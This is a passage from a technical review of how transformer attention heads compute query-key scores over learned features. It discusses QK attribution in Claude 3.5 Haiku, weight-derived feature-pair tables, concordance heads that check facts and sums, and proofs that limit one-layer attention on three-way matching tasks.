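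Removing one singular vector pair from W_QK would be a causal check. In a head with matching directions, this should eliminate one feature pair and leave the others unchanged. In the projected sum, it would lower the score of every listed pair by about 1.6% on average. If several weak pairs share a direction, as in Appendix E, removing it should eliminate all of them, along with the false matches between them.

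## Explaining real attention scores with learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to write each residual stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. This lets us split any attention score into contributions from feature pairs and look at the largest contributions.

### Expanding a score over a dictionary

An autoencoder only approximates the vectors at the two positions, so we write them as

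x_query = Σ_i a_i f_i + b + e_query

x_key = Σ_j c_j f_j + b + e_key

The numbers a_i and c_j are the strengths of the active features. The bias b is a constant vector that the autoencoder adds at every position, and the errors e_query and e_key are whatever it fails to reproduce. Multiplying out the bilinear form gives

score = Σ_ij a_i c_j f_i^T W_QK f_j + Σ_j c_j b^T W_QK f_j + Σ_i a_i f_i^T W_QK b + b^T W_QK b + error terms

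Kamath and colleagues call this expansion QK attribution. They train an autoencoder for each layer's residual stream, compute the terms for a chosen head and pair of positions, and sort them by size. If layer normalization comes before the head, they first apply a linear version of it to the feature vectors. With 50 active features at each position, there are 2,500 feature–feature terms, regardless of the dictionary's size.

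Of the three bias terms, usually only the one that pairs the query-side bias with key features affects attention, because the other two are the same for every key. This term accounts for the constant preferences for names and for correct answers described earlier.

The error terms can be larger than the autoencoder's overall reconstruction quality would imply. Suppose the autoencoder reproduces 90% of the squared length of both vectors, and W_QK treats all directions alike. The terms without an error then account for about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the variance in the score, which leaves 19% unexplained. The unexplained share can be higher or lower for a particular head, because the head reads only d_head directions and the autoencoder's training does not prioritize them.

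### Four prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most heads do nothing relevant on a given prompt, so Kamath and colleagues first look for the ones that matter. They pick two features that the model links across positions, such as "Sally" at one word and "say Sally" at a later one, and compute each head's share of the link. That share depends on the head's attention weight and on how strongly its OV circuit turns the earlier feature into the later one. They then expand the attention scores of the heads with the largest shares.

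One prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". This is an example of induction. In the first step, the model uses the pair described at the start, "first name" with "title preceding name", to mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. In the second step, heads attend from the final "Aunt" back to "Sally". Their scores combined a general tendency to attend to names with a specific tendency to attend to names of aunts and uncles.

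To test the specific preference, Kamath and colleagues chose 3% to 10% of Haiku's heads and scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally". They changed these features only in the attention scores, so the OV circuits could still copy "Sally" if the heads attended to it. After this change, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

The experiment shows that the key-side feature matters for the copying, but it doesn't show that any single head depends on that feature. Kamath and colleagues suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

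If the aunt's name is "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku answers "Sue". Here two interactions contribute independently:

| | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of aunt/uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature: "Mary" | strong | weak |
| Query feature: name of aunt/uncle | weak | strong |

This table has rank at least 2. In a table of rank 1, every entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, so the product of the two diagonal entries equals the product of the other two. Two strong diagonal entries would therefore require at least one of the others to be strong too. Kamath and colleagues saw several more independent interactions on this prompt, so 2 is only a lower bound on the number of dimensions involved.

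In the antonym case, the prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), and Haiku answers "grand" (large). The relevant heads had query-side features for "opposite" and key-side features for adjectives. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and started to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

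The question in the multiple-choice prompt is when World War II ended, and options A, B and C are 1776, 1945 and 1865. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features at the key positions of option B, and in some tests also added the same features to option A or C. They report that the results supported their account that the heads find the right option by attending to "correct answer" features. They could not fully explain how those features arise at "1945", because error terms hid the inputs from other positions.

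### From one prompt to a rule

QK attribution gives the feature pairs that contribute to one score on one prompt. The weights f_i^T W_QK f_j are the same for every text, but the strengths a_i and c_j vary, so a pair stored in the weights doesn't appear in the attribution if either feature is absent. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied Haiku again, using a tool that shows a head's behaviour across a large dataset. They often found that a head does something broader or odder than a single prompt suggests.

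One head attends from the second token of a year back to the first. Haiku's tokenizer splits 1776, for example, into "1" and "776". On individual examples, the leading pair was a feature for the three-digit ending at the query position and a feature for the token "1" at the key position. When Luger and colleagues tried every year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from the individual examples. The same head also joins up the pieces of long words and attends between line breaks, apparently as separate behaviours.

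They also returned to the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. In other kinds of text, such as sentiment classification or a dialogue between two speakers, it attended from features for "about to produce matching content" to features that mark some content as relevant. The specific features differed for each kind of text.

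Luger and colleagues then projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights. The closest features after projection were other markers of relevant content, although they are nearly orthogonal to it in the residual stream. The query side showed the same pattern. If the projections on each side coincided exactly, all these pairs would form one complete bipartite block and use one dimension of the head. The head would then also give a high score to the multiple-choice query feature paired with the sentiment key feature, but this would do no harm because the two never occur together. A list compiled prompt by prompt would contain many separate pairs without showing that they form one block.

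The real projections are close but not exact. Luger and colleagues suspect that this head has a single behaviour that needs many dimensions, but they call this a best guess because they examined only a few examples.

#### When the explanation lies at another key

A third head in Haiku attends to items that don't belong with the query. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that list five cities and say that all of them are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four cities.

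The head does this with negative pairs. With the averages subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. Expanding the foreign city's score would therefore show hardly any interaction between the country and that city. The foreign city gets so much attention because the other four cities have low scores.

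Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one query and one key at a time, so they would miss any rule that depends on competition among keys. They traced one puzzling case further, in which this head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. The leading pair consisted of an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambian feature. An earlier head had copied the Zambian feature to the "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, while replacing it with 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27.

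### Tables from the weights alone

We can also compute f_i^T W_QK f_j for every pair of features in a dictionary, without using any text. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* does this for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, using an existing dictionary of about 16,000 features. This gives each head a table of more than 250 million entries. Many of the strongest entries in the two heads it examines pair a feature with itself, as in content matching.

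Some of the strongest entries come in groups of four, which the post calls "mutual-exclusion tetrads". These are the values for two features in head 7 whose automatic labels are "conditional phrases or questions" and "technical terms and parameters related to performance metrics":

```
                          key
                   conditional   technical
query conditional     0.328       −0.327
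      technical      −0.324        0.322
```

Two of the four feature pairs raise the attention score and two lower it, all by almost the same amount. The table is therefore very close to 0.325 times the outer product of (1, −1) with itself, which has rank one. In this head, the two features act as opposite ends of a single direction.

Counting entries can also mislead for head 0. Of its 31 strongest entries, 14 share one query feature, labeled "numerical patterns or symbols related to lists or sequences", and therefore fit into a single rank-one term. The post suggests that some features recur because the normalization weights amplify them. It also leaves out rotary position embeddings and warns that many of the GPT-4o-generated labels are poor. Its query-key tables were generally harder to interpret than its OV-circuit tables.

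Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, analysed such tables on a larger scale in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama-3.1-8B. They applied softmax to each row, as if every feature in the dictionary were a separate key. A feature counts as a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, its ten strongest partners receive more than 95% of this simulated attention. It counts as a "key hub" if it receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention from each of its ten strongest queries. Every layer of all three models had features of both kinds, usually specialised in only a few heads.

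They then removed individual features while the model processed real text. They compared each removal with that of a non-specialist feature that was active at the same position and had a similar vector length. Depending on the model and layer, removing a query specialist typically changed the head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the comparison feature, and removing a key hub changed it 9 to 37 times as much. The tables therefore identify features that matter for attention. They are weaker evidence about pairs, because the test for query specialists measured how much the attention changed, not whether it moved away from the predicted partner.

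Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, connected feature pairs to a head's output. They trained an autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and tried to predict when each output feature is active. For each output feature, they took the 100 key features that promote it most through the OV circuit, then paired each key feature with the 100 query features that have the highest attention scores with it. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by weight or by their estimated effect on a small set of texts.

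The pair "If" at the key position and "then" at the query position was nearly enough to describe one output feature in the first layer. Most features needed more pairs, but about 100 described a majority of them well. The rules worked less well in higher layers. The test was also fairly easy, since the rules only had to separate texts where a feature was most active from texts where it was completely inactive.

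Friedman and colleagues also looked for distractors, key features that draw more attention from the same query than the promoting keys do, but suppress the output feature. For example, a head might promote "English" at the word "speaks" if the text mentions a Canadian city, but not if it mentions Montreal. More than a quarter of the output features in the first layer had a distractor. When pairs that promote a feature compete with pairs that suppress it, the result can depend on how often each occurs. Texts that activate a feature rarely reveal its distractors, because a distractor matters mainly in texts where the feature is inactive.

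### Dictionaries made for queries and keys

An ordinary autoencoder is trained to reproduce the whole residual stream, including information that a given attention layer does not use. In 2024, researchers instead trained two dictionaries for each of layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, one that produces the queries of all twelve heads and one that produces the keys. They trained the dictionaries mainly to reproduce the attention weights. An additional loss kept the queries and keys close to the originals, because otherwise the dictionaries could rotate both together without changing any score.

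Each dictionary had 2,400 features, of which 14 to 20 were active at a typical position. Each pair of a query feature and a key feature has one entry per head, which is the dot product of their outputs. With 12 heads, a layer has 2,400 × 2,400 × 12, or about 69 million, possible entries. In a second stage, the researchers multiplied every entry by a trainable mask. Training penalised entries left on, while still requiring the attention weights to match the model's. Between 25,000 and 51,000 entries remained, fewer than 0.1%, and the reconstructed attention still looked accurate.

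This percentage makes the tables look sparser than they are. In both dictionaries, 80% to 95% of the features stopped being active during training, so the mask could remove their entries with no loss of accuracy. The mask kept 10% to 20% of the possible pairs among the remaining features. Replacing the model's attention with the reconstruction reduced performance only slightly, but this is a lenient test, because GPT-2 is less sensitive to damage to its attention weights than to damage to other components.

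Some of the surviving pairs made sense, such as a month at the query position with a number that could be the day at the key position. Others were very hard to interpret. One pair involving names was the most active in both a head that copies names and a head that suppresses copying. Because the two heads respond to the same pair but have opposite effects, we can't distinguish them from a list of pairs without also examining their OV circuits. One query feature that was active at many positions paired with the marker at the beginning of the text. This suggests that a query feature, and not only a bias, can make a head attend to the first token by default.

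The researchers suspected that their dictionaries were badly trained. The method may also be hard to scale, because it has to build the complete table before the mask can shrink it. Doubling the size of both dictionaries quadruples the number of entries in that table.

### Subtracting covariances

Lee and colleagues avoid dictionaries altogether. They choose a feature in advance and compare keys that match the query in this feature with keys that don't, while keeping everything else the same on average. For each group they average the outer product of the query q and the key k, and then subtract:

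ΔC = E[q k^T | match] − E[q k^T | no match]

The result, ΔC, is a d_head × d_head matrix in which everything the two groups share cancels. Its trace is the average difference in score between matching and non-matching keys. Its singular vectors give the directions that carry the feature in the queries and in the keys. Lee and colleagues estimate how many dimensions the feature uses by counting how many of the largest singular values are needed for their squares to reach 99% of the total over all singular values.

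They checked the method on the toy heads described earlier, which had to find one of 16 items by two properties with r_1 and r_2 numbers. When the head had enough dimensions for both, the method recovered r_1 and r_2. To test the directions, they took the keys of two items and exchanged only the parts that lie along them:

new key = k_original + P (k_target − k_original)

where P is the projection onto the key-side directions, and the target's key changes in the opposite way. Exchanging both properties moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one, while exchanging random directions of the same number moved much less. When r_1 + r_2 exceeded d_head and the properties shared dimensions, the method no longer recovered the right numbers. So it is least reliable in heads that store more than they have room for.

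#### Categories and boxes

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one task, the model reads a list of items and has to find those in a given category, such as fruits. They studied the three heads that attended most selectively to the right items, and computed a separate ΔC for each of five categories from 2,000 prompts. Each ΔC had rank 1, and together they gave a five-dimensional space. Swapping the parts of two keys that lie in this space moved much of the attention from an item in one category to an item in another, but not all of it, so the heads must also use information outside the space.

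The rank of 1 is weak evidence that the head treats all fruits alike. If the query for "fruits" is nearly the same in every prompt, ΔC is close to a single outer product of that query and the difference between the average fruit key and the average other key. The estimated rank would then be close to 1 even if the head distinguished many kinds of fruit.

In the other task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about one object's box. A model can find the box using the object's place in the order (the jam came second, for example) or the object's identity. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 prompts with nine objects each and found nine heads in Llama that attended to the right box often enough to study. They isolated order by shuffling the same objects, and identity by comparing each prompt with a copy whose question was about a different object.

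Order usually took two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. These numbers differed between heads but stopped growing once the comparison included enough objects, as we would expect if a head compares objects in a small compressed space instead of giving each one its own dimension. Swapping either part of the keys moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. The test for order used objects that were not used to compute ΔC, so its result doesn't depend on particular words.

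Lee and colleagues also split each query, and therefore the score, into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. In their example, the order and identity parts left some of the score unexplained and were sometimes higher for the wrong box. If the order and identity directions overlap, the result depends on which set comes first, because that set takes the shared part. The method's main limitation is that it can only find features someone has already thought of. In the toy task, the heads split each property into its separate numbers, so even a correctly recovered feature may combine several units that the model treats separately.

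### Making attention sparse first

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model before interpreting it. They added a gate to every connection between a query position and a key position. The gate opens with a probability that depends on the attention score, and the head's output becomes

output = Σ_key gate(query, key) · weight(query, key) · W_O W_V x_key

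where each gate is 0 or 1. Training minimises the expected number of open gates as long as the model's prediction loss stays below a chosen limit. If the loss rises above the limit, the training puts more weight on prediction, and if it falls below, it puts more weight on closing gates.

Softmax compares a score with all the others in its row, but a gate depends on one score alone, so each score can be interpreted by itself. A positive score means the gate is more likely open than closed. If all the gates are closed, the head writes nothing, so it doesn't need to put unused attention on the first token.

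Draye and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on texts of 64 tokens and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on texts of 512 tokens. Only 0.22% of the connections stayed open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. GPT-2 has far fewer than one open connection per query on average, so a typical head reads nothing in most positions.

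The mechanisms behind particular answers became smaller too. On a task where the model repeats a sequence of letters, 9 heads in the sparse model were enough to explain 90% of its preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original GPT-2. Across a range of tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

Draye and colleagues also traced links between features, as Kamath and colleagues had done. The sparse GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads than the original model to account for 90% of a link, and 16.1 times fewer combinations of a head, a query position and a key position. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five such combinations in the sparse model carried 80% of the link from "large" to "small", while the original model used more than forty heads. The queries depended mainly on features for the surrounding punctuation,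 and the keys depended mainly on features for both "opposite" and "large".

They describe this as agreeing with the antonym case in Haiku, but it agrees only partly, because the "opposite" features that Kamath and colleagues inhibited were at the query position. The two models may solve the task differently, and the retraining may also have changed how GPT-2 solves it. The sparse model's similar loss shows that it predicts text about as well as the original, but not that it uses the same feature pairs.

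### Counting a head's pairs

No one seems to have counted the feature pairs in a trained head and compared the number with d_head. The masked tables for GPT-2 small come closest. Their 25,000 to 51,000 surviving entries, divided among twelve heads, average about 2,100 to 4,300 per head, far more than the d_head of 64. The researchers did not make this comparison, and they did not report a count for each head or the rank of the masked tables.

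If the surviving pairs were arbitrary and equally strong, with about 17 active features on each side, the noise formula for the projected sum would give interference 3.5 to 5 times as large as the signal. Attention hardly changed when the mask removed most of the interference between unlisted pairs, so the interference in the real heads must be much smaller. The surviving pairs probably form blocks, differ greatly in strength, or are partly an artefact of the dictionaries.

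The other counts measure different things. Friedman and colleagues needed about 100 pairs for just one of a head's many output features. Lee and colleagues found that order and identity together take up 11 to 13 dimensions, well below Llama's head width of 128, but these are only two chosen features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* finds a few singular vector pairs per prompt, but these are directions in one score and don't list what the head stores.

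Any count of feature pairs also depends on the dictionary. Suppose one dictionary has a feature for "first name" and one for "surname", and a larger dictionary splits each into ten by language. If the head treats all the languages alike, its one pair becomes 100 pairs, although its weights haven't changed and the pairs still use a single dimension. The count also depends on a cutoff, because almost every entry in a table of feature pairs is nonzero. A useful comparison with d_head would have to keep the dictionary fixed, remove as many pairs as possible without changing the head's attention, and report both the number of remaining pairs and the rank of their table.

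## What a pair-detecting head can and cannot compute

Most of the heads described so far use feature pairs to decide where to copy from. An induction head, for example, finds the earlier "Curie", and later layers use the copy. For some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the output that later layers use is the match itself, so these heads don't fit the view that attention only moves information and the MLP layers do the computing.

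### Heads that check whether two things fit

Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated colour, as they had expected. They traced "Yes" to a feature for plausible properties of things and "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features drew on similar input at "banana", including many general noun features, but clearly different sets of heads carried that input. They call these concordance heads for "Yes" and discordance heads for "No".

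The same heads also check sums. For "18+5=23?", they attend from "23" to "5", and the relevant query-side features stand for numbers that are 5 apart. The same feature pair has opposite effects on the two kinds of head:

| Query feature | Key feature | Concordance score | Discordance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | banana | rises | falls |
| red | banana | falls | rises |
| numbers 5 apart | 5 | rises | falls |
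| numbers 5 apart | 6 | falls | rises |

To test this account, Kamath and colleagues took the prompt with "yellow" and changed only the query-side input to these heads, strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one. The concordance heads then attended to "banana" less, the discordance heads attended to it more, and Haiku's answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse the answer.

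Changing Haiku's answer from "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing it from "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that an answer has to pass several checks to be judged correct, so one failed check is enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 without multiplying. But the difference could also arise if Haiku started out more confident in its "No" than in its "Yes".

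The eigenvalues of W_QK tended to be positive for concordance heads, which suggests that they match content, as induction heads do. They tended to be negative for discordance heads, which suggests a matcher with the opposite sign. A pure matcher can link "yellow" to "banana" only if earlier layers have added something about yellow to the vector at "banana". In that case the model has looked up the colour, though not as a separate answer. Alternatively, W_QK could store the pair as an individual fact. The eigenvalues don't rule this out, but a general rule seems more likely because the same heads check both colours and sums. Kamath and colleagues leave open which other properties these heads can check.

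Similar heads exist in smaller models. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) had four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge worked solutions to simple addition problems. They found "consistency heads" that attend strongly between the digits of the calculated result and those of the final answer when the digits agree. In "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", these heads link the two 1s but not the 3 and the 6.

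This check misses an error that appears in both places. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of cases correctly when only one of the numbers was wrong, but only 12% when both were given as 16. Yet all four models could complete the equation correctly. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained a linear probe on the residual stream and found that the correct sum becomes readable only in higher layers, after the consistency heads. A head can compare only what earlier layers have made available, so these heads cannot use the sum. Copying the residual stream from layer 22 back into layer 1 raised accuracy on the repeated errors by about 81 percentage points.

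### How a detected pair becomes a result

A high score affects later layers only through what the OV circuit writes to the residual stream. In the banana example, the concordance heads turn features at "banana" into "plausible property" features at the position of the colour, while the discordance heads turn them into "discordant statement" features. The attention weights determine which of these two kinds of feature appears.

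Suppose a head attends to the first token unless the query and some key form a listed pair, and its OV circuit writes the same vector r for every noun and nothing for the first token. The head then writes almost exactly r if "banana" matches the query, and almost nothing if no key matches. The result is close to a yes-or-no feature at the query position, where an MLP layer or a later head can use it.

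The head's output doesn't identify the pair. A head that detects both "yellow" with "banana" and "ripe" with "banana" writes the same vector for both pairs. The query's own features are still in the residual stream, so a later MLP layer can combine them with the head's output. The one-layer model that predicts "keep … in bay" has no MLP layer to do this.

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni gave only a preliminary account of the OV circuit. Their main difficulty was that heads often attend to several positions at once, and mixing the vectors could destroy the sparsity that their constructions need. Suppose a head averages over ten keys, each with five active features and none shared. It then writes 50 features at a tenth of their original strength. For a later head that reads them, the ratio of noise to signal is √10 times as large as it would be if the first head had copied from only one key. By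 the noise formula, the later head can hold only a tenth as many pairs.

Features that all ten keys share, however, keep their full strength in the average, so a concordance head that relies on general noun features could spread its attention over several nouns and still write a clear result. Whether this happens in Haiku is unknown, because Kamath and colleagues could not say exactly which features the OV circuit takes as input.

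### Matching pairs and matching triples

Each attention score involves only one query position and one key position. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) studied how this restriction limits what attention can compute. They used two tasks whose input is a sequence of N whole numbers from 1 to M. In Match2, each position must output 1 if its number and some number in the sequence add up to a multiple of M, and 0 otherwise. Match3 is the same, except that the sum is of the position's number and two others.

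One layer with a single head of width 3 can solve Match2 for any N. M may grow as fast as any fixed power of N, and the precision must be on the order of log M bits. The model may also apply any function to each position before and after attention, and it adds a blank token to the end of the sequence. The construction places the numbers on a circle, as in the example of matching tokens, but runs the key side in the opposite direction:

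score = s · cos(2π(x_i + x_j)/M)

The score reaches its maximum s only when the two numbers match. The third dimension gives the blank token a score of s for every query. Real tokens have a value of 1 and the blank token has a value of 0, so the head outputs the share of its attention that goes to real tokens. That share is at least 1/3 if there is a match and at most 1/6 if there isn't, and a small MLP converts it to 1 or 0. The scale is s = M² ln(6N), or about 8.7 million for N = 1,000 and M = 1,001.

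Match3 is much harder for one layer. Let m be the head width, H the number of heads and p the number of bits of precision. Sanford and colleagues proved that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for all sufficiently large N and any M ≥ N + 1, no one-layer transformer solves Match3 on every sequence if

m · p · H ≤ c · N / log log N

The layer therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the text, even with unlimited computation at each position.

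In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, each know half of a sequence whose first number is 0. For each i from 2 upwards, Alice's half contains either i or a filler, and Bob's half contains either M − i or a filler. The first position belongs to a matching triple only if, for some i, both halves contain the number rather than the filler. In the worst case, Alice and Bob must exchange about N/2 bits to check this. But a head's output is a weighted average, so Alice can send Bob the totals for her half. With a layer that solved Match3, they would need only about m · p · H bits, apart from the log log factor. If the layer is small, this is fewer than N/2.

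*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves a similar limit for M = 2N − 2 and layers whose size grows more slowly than any power of N. Its proof sets the first number to 1, so the correct output at the first position depends on whether two of the other numbers add up to −1, modulo M. The query at that position is the same for every sequence, and the answer depends on a relation between two keys, but no score from that position compares two keys. Competition in the softmax lets two heads solve the XOR language, but it does not remove this limit.

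For a real layer, the limit matters only in very long texts. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads of width 128, so m · p · H is 65,536 at 16-bit precision. The argument by Sanford and colleagues can rule out such a layer only when N/2 is larger than this, so only for texts longer than about 131,000 tokens. The argument is also about the worst case, so a layer that fails on some sequences could still be right on most.

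### Checking a condition on three numbers

Whether 18 + 5 = 23 is a condition on three numbers at three positions. In the first layer, the score between "23" and "5" is the same whether the text says "18+5" or "17+5", so no single head there can check the sum. A deeper model can do it in steps:

1. A head attends from "23" to "18" and copies the number.
2. An MLP layer combines the two numbers, now at the same position, into the feature "numbers 5 apart".
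3. A later head matches this feature with "5" at the key position.
4. That head's OV circuit writes that the statement is plausible.

Kamath and colleagues found the match in step 3. The first two steps are one way to produce the feature it needs. This method also saves space because the later head needs only 100 pairs, one for each interval, whereas there are 10,000 correct sums if the two numbers being added each range from 0 to 99.

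An MLP layer is enough to combine two matches when each key relates to the query but not to the other key. Suppose a model should detect "it" with both a pet and a piece of furniture earlier in the text. One head detects the pet and another the furniture, and each writes a 1 if its target is present. A neuron that computes ReLU(h_1 + h_2 − 1) from the two outputs, h_1 and h_2, is then active only if both are present.

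The steps for checking a sum work because the form of the equation shows which number to combine with 23. In Match3, any number could be the right partner, so a position might have to keep track of N different sums. Sanford and colleagues show that the task becomes easy again if the input provides a hint:

| Task | Sufficient model |
|---|---|
| Match2 | One layer, one head of width 3 |
| Match3, where the other two numbers are neighbours | Two layers, one head of width 3 in each |
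| Match3, where both other numbers are within K positions | One layer, one head with a width on the order of K log N |

For neighbouring numbers, the first layer adds each number to the next one, and the second layer applies the Match2 construction to the sums. If all three numbers are close together, one head can gather all the numbers within K positions, and the MLP can then check them.

Sanford and colleagues think language usually provides such hints. A model can link a subject, verb and object by combining two of them and then adding the third, and the three words are often close together. The researchers think language modelling probably doesn't require Match3 in its general form.

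It is still unknown whether more layers would solve the general task. Two layers with one head each are enough for the special sequences in the Alice and Bob proof. The first layer can match each of Alice's numbers with its partner in Bob's half, and the second can pass any match to the first position. For arbitrary sequences, Sanford and colleagues conjecture that the width, precision, number of heads or number of layers must still grow as some power of N. They support this only with a heuristic argument that, if the three matching numbers are at random positions, a small model is unlikely to bring any two of them together before it has computed that they belong together.

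*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers (2026)* supports this view with a conditional result for a different three-way task. Given many vectors of zeros and ones, the model must determine whether any three of them have no coordinate where all three are 1. One head takes about N² steps to compare all N positions with each other. If the task requires about N³ steps, as computer scientists commonly assume, the total number of heads across all layers must grow almost as fast as N, however deep the model is.

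### Attention to two keys at once

Sanford and colleagues also describe an attention head that scores one query with two keys together. It has a query vector q and two kinds of key vector, k and k′:

score = Σ_a q_a · k_a · k′_a

Each term multiplies three numbers, so one dimension can detect a feature triple just as an ordinary head detects a feature pair. The softmax runs over all pairs of key positions. A single head of this kind of width 5 solves Match3 under the same conditions on M and p as for Match2. Four dimensions are enough to express the cosine of a sum of three angles, and the fifth is for the blank token.

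A third-order head requires far more computation than an ordinary head. With 1,000 tokens, it computes a billion scores instead of a million. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods (2026)* describes this as a major bottleneck, though it also reports a later algorithm that runs in nearly linear time.

*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations (2025)* compares trained models on a version of Match3 that asks whether a sequence contains any matching triple. As training data and layers increased, ordinary attention consistently lagged behind both third-order attention and triangle multiplication, a method that stores a separate vector for every pair of positions. With few layers, triangle multiplication did best. The difference therefore appears in trained models as well as in proofs, but the experiment shows this only for a task designed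 to require triples.

### Yes-or-no features and continuous quantities

The pair account treats features as present or absent. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni expect the account to explain only part of what a network does, and think most of the network's computations may be continuous. One commenter on their notes doubted that even induction heads are cleanly boolean in language models, since they often respond to meaning as well as exact repetition.

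*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a continuous comparison. To decide where to break lines in text with a fixed line width, Haiku has to compare the number of characters already on the line with the line's width. It represents the character count along a curve in the residual stream, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150. When the researchers replaced the part of the vector in these six dimensions with the average for another count, Haiku changed where it broke the line.

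The comparison takes place in attention. In some heads, W_QK rotates one curve onto the other with an offset, so the score is high when the difference between the two counts is in a certain range. Together, several heads with different offsets estimate how many characters are left.

In principle, this is also a list of pairs. To detect that exactly 10 characters remain, a head could pair each line width from 11 to 150 with the count that is 10 lower. No two of these 140 pairs share a feature, so an exact solution needs 140 dimensions. The rotation needs only about six, but it gives nearly as high a score when 9 or 11 characters remain. These near misses count as errors in the counting task, but they are useful to a model that has to predict whether the next word still fits.

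Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid. Ten features cover the whole curve, and about two are active for most counts, so a table of feature pairs can approximate the rotation. They say splitting the curve into features complicates the explanation unnecessarily. But they began with features because finding the curve took much more work and required knowing which quantity to look for. The bilinear form allows either description, since the same product that computes an AND of zeros and ones also multiplies graded strengths.

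The banana example doesn't show which description suits the concordance heads, because Kamath and colleagues compared a clearly right colour with a clearly wrong one. Testing "green" or "brown" would be more informative. If the heads measure how well a colour fits, the scores for these colours should fall between those for "yellow" and "red".

Continuous curves may not be common either. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for curves representing bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found similar curves when a token's identity determined the quantity. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract it from the meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. But Haiku has a clean curve for character count, which also requires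 adding up information from many positions, so the result may depend on the model as well as the task.
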